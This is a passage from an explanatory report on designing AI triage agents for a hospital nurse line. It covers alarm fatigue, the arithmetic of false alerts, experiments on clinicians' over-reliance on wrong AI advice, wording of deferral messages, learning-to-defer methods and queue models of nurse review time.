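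The evidence that distrust slows responses is weaker, because none of these studies varied the rate of false alarms while keeping the workload the same. Psychology experiments show that people respond more slowly to alarms that are often false. In the 2017 study, nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8. The newer nurses may not yet have learned to distrust the monitors, or they may not yet have learned which alarms can wait. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue (*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, 2023).

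Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patient charts in which experts identified drug-interaction warnings that clinicians had wrongly dismissed. The only factor linked to these mistakes was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time.

Ward nurses seem to ignore most alarms for good reasons, and a heavy workload slows their responses further. But they can only choose well which alarms to answer if they can tell them apart. Critical alarms often have their own sound, and a nurse may know that a child was stable ten minutes ago. In the 2015 study, however, the message on the nurse's phone contained only the room number and the word "monitor". An AI agent that sends every escalation with the same tone and heading would leave a triage nurse just as poorly informed.

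### The arithmetic of rare emergencies

On the nurse line with 1,000 calls a week, most of the agent's flags were false because only 20 calls were urgent. If its sensitivity rose from 90% to 95% and its specificity stayed at 90%, it would flag 19 urgent calls and 98 non-urgent ones, so still only about one flag in six would be correct.

Increasing the sensitivity to 100% would add only one real flag to the 117. A specificity of 98% would cut the false flags from 98 to about 20, so about half of all flags would be real.

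| | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 98% | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent calls flagged, of 20 | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Harmless calls flagged, of 980 | 98 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are real | 16% | 49% | 46% |
| Nursing time at six minutes a flag | 11.7 hours | 3.9 hours | 3.7 hours |

The agent in the last column misses two more emergencies than the one in the first column but sends less than a third as many flags. It could still be the safer of the two. If nurses recognise 95% of the real emergencies among 37 flags but only 80% among 117, they would catch about 16 emergencies a week with the agent that sends fewer flags and 15 with the other.

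These recognition rates are invented, so a hospital would have to measure its own. It should also consider that a nurse who overlooks a flagged call may come back to it later, whereas nobody may ever look at a call the agent didn't flag.

Emergencies can be even rarer in hospitals. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026) tested a warning tool on records from children's intensive care, where one would expect many emergencies. The records covered 60,251 patient-days and contained 504 critical deteriorations, fewer than one per hundred patient-days.

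### What clinicians want from AI alerts

For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026), Barry, Purdue and colleagues spent three days in a heart-surgery intensive care unit in November 2023, asking staff about a planned AI system that would predict complications. All 14 participants, from new nurses to surgeons, brought up alarm fatigue. One nurse estimated that 85% of the unit's alarms were false, close to the 89% that Drew and colleagues measured.

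The unit already had an AI system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the researchers did not test a new tool. Staff rarely used the system and thought it was inaccurate for heart-surgery patients, whose other complications can look like sepsis. One doctor considered at least 99% of the alerts in the record system unhelpful, but would log in at once for an urgent alert that came once a week and proved reliable.

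Participants who gave a figure wanted an alert only when the AI was 75% to 100% confident. At the lowest of these figures, 75%, the AI on the nurse line could raise only about six false flags a week alongside the 19 real ones, which would require a specificity of 99.4%.

The rule would also be bad for a nurse line. A patient on a blood thinner with a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull needs a nurse now, even though nine in ten such calls will turn out to be harmless. The clinicians in the study were thinking of predictions about patients they were already watching, whereas a caller the agent doesn't escalate may get no human attention.

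*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that developers agree on an "alert budget" with the clinical team before training a model. In its example, an AI system calculates a risk score for each of 20 patients six times a day. If 5% of the 120 daily scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If staff will tolerate only two, at most 1.7% of scores can trigger an alert. The team also sets a minimum share of alerts that must be actionable, such as one in three.

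This is a sensible way to plan, as long as the hospital also checks how many emergencies the agent would miss within the budget. If that number is too high, the hospital needs a better agent or more nurses.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, a newer type of monitoring system. The alerts had negative effects in 30 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

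Asking staff whether alerts fatigue them can mislead. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interviewee said the record system's alerts caused no fatigue because nobody relied on them. A hospital that surveyed only fatigue might conclude that such a system was working well.

### Reducing noise and reducing harm

Hospitals can cut many alarms by widening the limits that trigger them. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies of alarm management. In one, staff on a children's unit adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15%. Non-actionable alarms fell by up to 43%, apparently with no loss of patient safety. In another, the total number of alarms rose after staff tailored the limits to each patient. The review also cites a meta-analysis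 in which alarm-management programmes had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

A short delay before an alarm sounds helps with some conditions but is risky with others. In the San Francisco cardiac unit, monitors produced 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart tracing that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The change counts as a sign of this only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91% of the alarms were shorter, so a one-minute delay would have removed them with little risk.

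A 30-second delay would have removed 93% of the correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but also slowed the response to 12 life-threatening episodes. An agent on the phone can use a delay better than a monitor can, because it can ask questions in that time, such as whether the patient hit their head.

Removing duplicates is a promising way to reduce alerts in the medical record. In the New York clinics, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats. Ancker and colleagues recommend removing these repeats, but they did not test the effect. At a children's hospital they cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, so most of the remaining alerts were still unwelcome.

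After alerting staff about a patient, some prediction tools send no more alerts about that patient for a set period. The children's intensive care study tried periods of 12 and 24 hours. Such a pause could be dangerous on a nurse line, because a patient who calls again an hour later may be getting worse. The agent should merge the second call with the first only after checking that nothing has changed.

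Hospitals can also route alarms by role. In the unit that Barry and colleagues observed, nurses often checked the data before anyone notified a doctor, and they could fix some problems themselves, such as a loose ventilator tube. This means fewer interruptions for doctors, but nurses still receive all the false alarms.

Most studies of these measures count alarms, and few show whether patients are harmed less. Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers rarely assessed patient outcomes directly. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and also found little direct evidence about safety. In one programme they describe, sound levels fell modestly, but the improvement was less durable at follow-up.

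In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026), hospitals switched on an AI filter for 445 patients with implanted heart recorders. Clinicians then reviewed 41% fewer alerts, down from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter saves a lot of work, but its safety depends on how many of the suppressed alerts were real.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) tested a manual for intensive care nurses. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with its cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 39% to 47%, so nurses still silenced, ignored or delayed answering more than half of the alarms.

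A few studies of AI alerts report whether patients were harmed. Emory Healthcare in Georgia tried a sensor that alerts staff when a patient is about to get out of bed. Falls and injuries from falls decreased in the pilot unit, and Emory extended the system to five more hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). The manufacturer's founder estimates that the sensor gives 30 to 60 seconds' warning for some patients. Nurses in Philadelphia took ten minutes to answer a typical alarm, so the sensor can prevent falls only if staff treat its alerts as urgent. The pilot does not show how much of the decrease in falls was due to the sensor and how much to the new routines around it.

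*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 35,627 admissions to general wards, where an AI tool flagged 2,906 patients as high risk. Staff could ignore the alerts, and they reassessed or treated 48% of the flagged patients within 24 hours. About 15 of these patients (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with about 31 (2.07%) of the other flagged patients. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk was 46% lower when staff responded.

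The true benefit may be much smaller, because staff chose which alerts to act on and may have passed over patients who were already dying. If a patient's heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, the study may also have counted the case as one with no response, which would make responding look more effective than it was. A trial that randomly assigned wards to receive the alerts would avoid both problems.

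## Controlled experiments on how clinicians check AI output

A nurse who opens an agent's escalation immediately still has to judge whether its contents are right. Researchers can rarely measure how well staff do this in everyday hospital work, because nobody has a list of the outputs that were wrong. In an experiment, they can plant errors and count how many the clinicians catch.

### Faulty advice and faulty drafts

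Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases for doctors with error-free recommendations and 76.1% for those with the faulty set.

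These averages include the three cases where both groups saw sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that had one. Every participant had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so a course of that length is not much protection. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice than with advice that was wrong half the time.

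AI agents often give clinicians drafts to sign. To test how well doctors check them, Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

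A required signature therefore guarantees much less than it seems to. In 2024, reviewers judged 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients unsafe to send unedited (Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*). If doctors missed two-thirds of those, nearly five unsafe replies in 100 would reach patients. Newer models probably write fewer unsafe drafts, but their errors may be harder to catch because a doctor who has just approved 200 good drafts has little reason to read the next one closely.

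Doctors may be more careful in practice than in Biro's simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Editing a draft doesn't necessarily mean checking it for errors, since a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone without noticing that the dose is wrong.

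Review can work well when the reviewer has something to compare the draft with. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed speech-recognition notes. The doctor who held the conversation remembers it, and a typist can play the recording. Comparison is harder for a doctor checking a reply to a patient's message, who has to open the chart, and for a triage nurse reading an agent's summary, who did not hear the call.

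In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, and warns that fixing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

### Earlier experiments with wrong advice

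Dratsch and colleagues found the largest effect in a 2023 study of mammogram reading. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed new AI product suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the AI suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

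Some of this may be deference to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts a study in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians human-written advice, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried. Hospitals should therefore expect a similar problem when a second human reviewer sees the first opinion.

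Less experienced staff also have more to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased lists removed much of the benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals, which found that wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

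A drawback of planting errors is that the researchers choose how often they occur and how convincing they are. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) planted no errors, so any mistakes were the AI's own. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation, and in the other 120 it ran hidden from the doctor.

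The doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) where that suggestion was visible and wrong. This figure overstates over-reliance, because doctors who could not see the wrong suggestion still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). A misleading case can lead both the doctor and the software to the same wrong diagnosis. The remaining difference of about 17 points could be due to chance.

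Any study that counts only how often clinicians agree with a wrong AI will overstate the harm the AI does. The trial by Qazi and colleagues avoids this problem because it compared two groups on the same cases. The Spanish assistant did more good than harm overall. After adjustment, doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. One of that study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

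### Errors of omission

In all of these experiments, the clinician could see the wrong output. Accepting it is an *error of commission*. An *error of omission* occurs when a clinician misses a problem because the AI did not flag it.

Early evidence of omissions came from breast screening, where the software of the time marked suspicious areas on mammograms. When its marks were wrong, readers missed cancers that they had recognised without it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents* also cites a population-scale study in which accuracy was 0.871 with such software and 0.919 without it, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

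The radiologists looked at every image, but an agent that hands over only some of its cases removes that safeguard. On the nurse line, two of the 884 calls the agent keeps each week are emergencies, and even alert nurses can't catch them because they never see those calls. If one of the two patients calls back, the nurse may take the agent's earlier decision as a sign that the problem is minor.

The hospital could have a nurse review a random 5% of the calls the agent kept. At six minutes each, these 44 calls a week would take about four and a half hours, and the nurse would find a missed emergency about every ten weeks. The review is a reasonable way to estimate how many emergencies the agent misses, but it would come too late to help most of those patients.

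Agents also leave information out of the cases they hand over. Suppose the message about the dizzy patient lists a fall, low blood pressure and a new blood pressure tablet, but leaves out the blood thinner. The nurse may well adjust the tablet and close the case. *For the record* makes the same point about AI-drafted notes, where a reader has to notice that something is missing, whereas a wrong dose is visible on the page.

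### What a deferral message should reveal

Most research on AI that defers assumes that a clinician who receives a deferred case will treat it as if there had been no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients. The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Each cause has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions for every patient.

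Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions where the AI's prediction was marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with the deferral message |
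|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the clinicians from giving treatments that patients did not need. But they still left out needed treatments, which is the worse kind of error for a nurse line. They did this about as often as the clinicians who had seen the wrong predictions, and clearly more often than with no AI.

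Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the AI had found nothing. Before starting, they had all ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a warning in the instructions was not enough. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. For example, if the AI rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, heart failure is the easier diagnosis to think of.

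Clinicians who had never used such tools missed needed treatments 13 percentage points more often with AI than without it, compared with only two points more often for those who had used them. Practice may solve much of the problem, although the experienced users were also older and more often doctors, and the study was too small to compare such groups reliably.

Results could be better in practice, because everyone did the cases without AI first and tiredness may explain some of the change from that baseline. But they could also be worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A real agent won't have those diagnoses, so it would show some of its wrong predictions and withhold more of the correct ones.

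In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues separately tested the effects of telling people that an AI had deferred and telling them what it would have predicted. Participants judged whether there was an animal in photographs from wildlife cameras. Each person saw 80 images on which the AI had deferred: 20 with no information from the AI, 20 with the fact that it had deferred, 20 with its prediction and 20 with both. People were significantly more accurate when told only that the AI had deferred.

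This result partly reflects the choice of photographs. Bondi and colleagues picked them so that the AI's prediction was right for half and wrong for half, so people lost nothing by not seeing predictions that were no better than chance. When an agent defers because it is unsure, its guess may be similarly unreliable and is probably better left out. But agents also defer because a rule requires it. If an agent passes on a request for a controlled drug, its account of the patient may be reliable, and the pharmacist should see it.

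The two experiments also differ in how many questions each case involved. Each wildlife photograph had a single question, so a deferral was a cue to look carefully at the whole image. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had three questions and saw answers to some of them. Most handoff messages likewise give several findings and leave something unanswered.

The safest reading of both studies is that the message should name what the AI has not assessed and ask staff to assess it. For the dizzy patient, it might read, "Not assessed: bleeding inside the skull. Please rule this out first." The nurse would then know what to look for without being given a guess about the answer. Neither study tested such wording, but a hospital could cheaply compare it with a plain deferral using written cases.

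### Time pressure and workload

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note that few experiments have examined how time pressure affects clinicians' use of AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Each time, the experts judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI, which made large errors on about half of the images.

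An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had been correct without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing the AI's wrong estimate. These cases were split evenly between images with and without a countdown, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. It did seem to make the errors larger, with final answers off by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 without it.

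Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). They divided the distance between an expert's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% would score 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a 2024 pathology paper by the same group, also reports more dependence on AI advice under time pressure.

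The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Nobody repeated the task without AI after two weeks, so some experts may have reversed their assessments simply because such estimates vary. With only 19 reversals in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference in how often they occurred.

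AI also helped people who were short of time. Under the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 percentage points alone and 12.2 with the AI. With no time limit, it was 13.6 alone and 11.7 with the AI. A rushed clinician may therefore do better with an imperfect AI than without one, but make larger mistakes when it misleads them.

A countdown poorly imitates a busy shift, where the pressure comes from other patients waiting. Cusacovich and colleagues came a little closer by recording how many consultations each doctor had completed in the previous two hours. The AI appeared to help less when doctors had completed more consultations, but the result was inconclusive. Those doctors were also at home and had been told to find a quiet place where nobody would interrupt them. A trial for nurse lines would need a second phone that rings while the nurse is reading the agent's message.

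### Clinicians who ignore correct advice

Other experiments suggest that clinicians pay AI too little attention. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

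The doctors may have rejected good advice, or they may never have received it, because they decided what to ask. A doctor who asks only about side effects will not get a diagnosis. In a later trial by Goh's team, doctors with GPT-4 did make better decisions about patient care, though they took longer.

The pathologists offer clearer evidence of reluctance, since they could see the AI's estimate. They reversed their judgment to agree with it in only 67 of 560 assessments, and 29 of those reversals corrected a mistake. Outside the laboratory, clinicians in Kenya did not always follow an AI system's red alerts, even when the alerts were sound.

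In the Spanish consultations, seeing the assistant's leading suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by similar amounts whether it was right or wrong. When it was right, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 82% of consultations if they could see it and 64% if they could not, a difference of about 18 points. When it was wrong, seeing it raised agreement by about 17 points. These results suggest something other than some clinicians trusting AI too much and others too little.

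The numbers are small and unadjusted, but they are consistent with doctors moving towards the AI's answer by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Such doctors benefit whenever the AI is right more often than they are. Telling them to be more sceptical would make them reject both good and bad advice. This matters on the nurse line, where most escalations are false alarms and nurses already have good reason to doubt them.

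### Remedies and their cost

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide before they see it. Clinicians who decide first can probably still benefit from AI. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors did better with an AI opinion than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own.

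On a nurse line, the rule conflicts with I-PASS, which puts illness severity first. The agent could show the urgency and the facts immediately, and reveal its suspected diagnosis and suggested plan only after the nurse has noted their own view. If each note takes a minute, 116 escalations a week would take up almost two hours of nursing time. The nurse should be able to skip the note when a patient may be bleeding.

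A system can force a pause by keeping the "approve" button inactive for some seconds. The pathology experiment gives little reason to expect much benefit, because the experts without a countdown reversed as many correct judgements as those who had ten seconds. Extra time might still make the errors smaller. A 30-second pause on each escalation would take about an hour a week, and a nurse with two callers waiting might well spend the pause on something else.

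In a 2023 study by Jabbour's team, a deliberately biased AI reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Image explanations showing what the AI had relied on did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

Showing clinicians every step an agent took may not be enough for them to catch its errors either. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared the reasoning and answers of several AI systems, and the study counted a system as "trusted" if they ranked its answer first. They trusted an incorrect answer from the agent in 49 cases (23.9%) and distrusted a correct one in only five (4.6%). They almost never ranked the agent's answer first when they disliked its reasoning, so they did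 use the reasoning, but convincing reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer.

*Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations help only when checking them is easier than solving the problem from scratch. A link to the moment in the call when the patient says "I hit my head" meets this condition, because the nurse can confirm the fact by listening for ten seconds. With a coloured patch on an X-ray, the doctor still has to read the X-ray. Adding such links is probably the cheapest improvement a hospital can make to an agent's messages, although they can't supply facts that the agent never asked about.

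Correcting the AI should be easy too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If a nurse can accept the agent's urgency level with one click but must fill out a form to change it, some wrong levels will go uncorrected just because of the form.

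A hospital can seed real work with test cases, which are invented cases containing known errors, and tell clinicians afterwards which ones they missed. Biro's simulation was in effect a single round of this, and it revealed a problem that was not apparent from the doctors' opinions of the drafts. If one in 20 items on the nurse line were a test, the nurses would get about six a week and spend just over half an hour on them. Within two months, the hospital would have about 50 results and a rough idea of how many errors its nurses catch.

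Biro's simulation was not designed to test whether the feedback would help clinicians catch more errors. The tests should be drafts or items in a review queue, because an invented emergency could take a nurse away from a real one.

Jabbour's deferral message, which withheld the AI's output, recovered five of the 12 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians had lost to wrong predictions. Some mathematical models go further and choose for each case whether to show the clinician any AI guidance. Kadem and Al-Khazraji (2025), in *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, propose that an agent should stop working when it detects that the clinician is not engaged enough to supervise it, but they report no measured effect. On a nurse line, the agent would tend to stop during the busiest hours, and callers would then wait for the same nurses who had been too busy to check its work.

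## The mathematics of when to defer and how much staff can absorb

If an agent stops whenever the nurses are busy, callers are left waiting, but if it never stops, nobody checks its mistakes. The right balance depends on how often the agent and the clinician are each wrong, how much harm an error does, and how long a review takes.

### The basic rule

Suppose an agent has reached an answer and can either act on it or hand the case over. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, h the chance that the clinician would be wrong about the same case, L the cost of an error, and r the cost of a review, which is mainly the clinician's time. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is pL. If it hands the case over, the expected cost is hL + r. Deferral is cheaper when pL > hL + r, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

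p > h + r/L

Suppose an error counts as 100 units of harm, a review counts as 2, and the clinician is wrong 5% of the time. The agent should then defer whenever its own chance of error is above 0.05 + 2/100 = 0.07, or 7%. Near the end of a shift, the clinician may be wrong 15% of the time, and a review may count as 5 units because it interrupts more urgent work. This raises the threshold to 0.15 + 5/100 = 0.20, so an agent with a 10% chance of error should hand the case to a fresh clinician but not to a tired one.

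The second threshold looks alarming for the patient who called at 18:50, dizzy after a fall. If the chance of a brain bleed is 10% and the agent is about to recommend rest, p is 0.10 and the call would not go to the nurse.

The mistake is using the clinician's general error rate for this call. A nurse can miss a bleed in at most 10% of such calls, because the other 90% have none. An error rate of 15% must therefore include patients without a bleed whom the nurse sends for a scan, and the formula gives each needless scan the same weight as a missed bleed.

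If the hospital counts only missed bleeds, and a tired nurse misses one in five, h for this call is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. The expected loss is 0.02 × 100 + 5 = 7 for handing over the call and 10 for keeping it, so the agent should escalate even to the tired nurse. A missed bleed is also far worse than 20 reviews, which strengthens the case. The threshold of 0.20 suits tasks where mistakes in either direction are about equally bad, such as sorting messages into folders.

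The rule also needs a trustworthy value of p, and language models often estimate their own chance of error poorly.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule for when to defer came from work on machines that read printed characters. In 1957, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that could decline to answer, an ability researchers now call the *reject option*. Rejecting more characters reduces errors but leaves more work for somebody else. If each rejection carries a fixed penalty, the machine should reject a character when its chance of error, multiplied by the penalty for an error, exceeds the penalty for a rejection. The rule does not take into account who reads the rejected characters or how well they read them.

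In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) extended the reject option to account for the human's error. In *learning to defer*, developers train a model together with a rule that decides which cases go to a person. Training minimizes the sum of the model's error on each case it answers and the human's error, plus a fixed penalty, on each case it defers. Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is the special case in which the human's error is the same for every input.

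The paper gives the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. With a reject option, the model would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases. The experiments used partly simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain.

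Such a system is awkward to train because standard methods make small adjustments, and a count of errors doesn't change smoothly. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) solved this by treating "defer" as another possible answer alongside the diagnoses and replacing the error count with a smoother score. For each training case, the score falls as the system favours the correct diagnosis, and also as it favours "defer" if the expert got that case right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this score leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the model (p > h in the notation above, with no penalty for reviews).

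CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023, works with a hospital's existing diagnostic AI. It takes the AI's confidence score for each case and uses past cases to learn the range of scores where clinicians did better than the AI. In a retrospective test on British breast screening, it cut false positives by a quarter without missing more cancers.

All of this work assumes that a human is available and that each deferral carries a fixed penalty. Lykouris and Weng (2024) note in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that the classical version also assumes the human answers immediately.

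### Three choices on real X-rays

For years, researchers tested learning to defer mostly on simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used the readings of real radiologists. Besides letting the AI decide or passing the case to a clinician alone, its system could pass the case to a clinician together with the AI's output.

The main dataset has 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists read with and without AI help. The system chose a reader for each of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger datasets, where they had to simulate both the AI and the AI-assisted clinicians.

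| Who decides | Accuracy, 324 X-rays with real readings | Accuracy, CheXpert (partly simulated) | Accuracy, VinDr-CXR (partly simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Clinician alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Clinician with AI guidance | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| System choosing between AI and clinician | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| System choosing among all three | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

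On the real readings, the system with three choices deferred 38% of cases. It was most accurate when its only input was the finding in question. Adding the AI's output or the image did not help. In effect, it had learned a short table of the best reader for each finding, which a hospital with good records could write by hand.

Puzzlingly, the system that chose between AI and clinician did no better than the AI alone, although a table that chooses between two readers should also beat both of them if they are good at different findings. Sun and colleagues suspect that the system learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. The jump from 92.0% to 97.5% may therefore exaggerate the value of the third choice. The study's "clinician" is also an average of the radiologists' merged readings, not an individual radiologist.

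If a nurse line with 1,000 calls a week deferred 38% of them, reviewing those calls at six minutes each would take 38 hours of nursing time a week, more than three times as much as the 116 escalations in the earlier example. The X-ray system does not factor in how much staff time is available.

### How long a handed-over case waits

Suppose one nurse can clear 12 handoffs an hour, at an average of five minutes each. In the simplest queue model, the mean time from a handoff's arrival to its completion is 1/(12 − a) hours, where a is the number arriving per hour. That is 20 minutes at nine arrivals an hour and 60 minutes at 11.

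| Handoffs arriving per hour | Share of the nurse's time in use | Mean time to completion | Share waiting over 15 minutes for the nurse to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 min | 11% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 min | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 min | 71% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 min | 85% |

Going from nine to 11 handoffs an hour triples the time because it leaves the nurse so little spare capacity. When a backlog forms, a nurse who receives nine cases an hour can clear it at three an hour, but one who receives 11 can clear only one an hour. At 12 or more arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit.

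The model assumes that handoffs arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are long, that the nurse takes cases in order and never slows down, and that nobody hangs up. Some of these assumptions make the waits too long. If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean time from handoff to completed review at 11 arrivals an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. A queue this close to capacity also takes many hours to build up, so a two-hour evening rush would produce shorter waits. Other factors can make real waits longer than the model predicts, because handoffs come in clusters and a shift change can stop the work altogether.

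The nurse's speed isn't fixed either. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) treats it as depending on whether the nurse chooses to confirm the AI's answer quickly or make an independent diagnosis. If a hospital's queue suddenly shortens, it should check whether nurses are confirming the AI's answers without reading them.

Besanson (2026) applies the same kind of queue model to escalations in *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents in regulated work. He concludes that escalation rules and staffing have to be set together, because the rules determine how many cases reach staff. He also compares the expected wait with the time in which an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, human oversight is only nominal. For a possible brain bleed, the equivalent limit is the time in which treatment can still help.

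Hospitals can shorten the wait for urgent cases by giving them priority. Suppose 11 handoffs arrive per hour, and the nurse finishes each case before taking the next urgent one.

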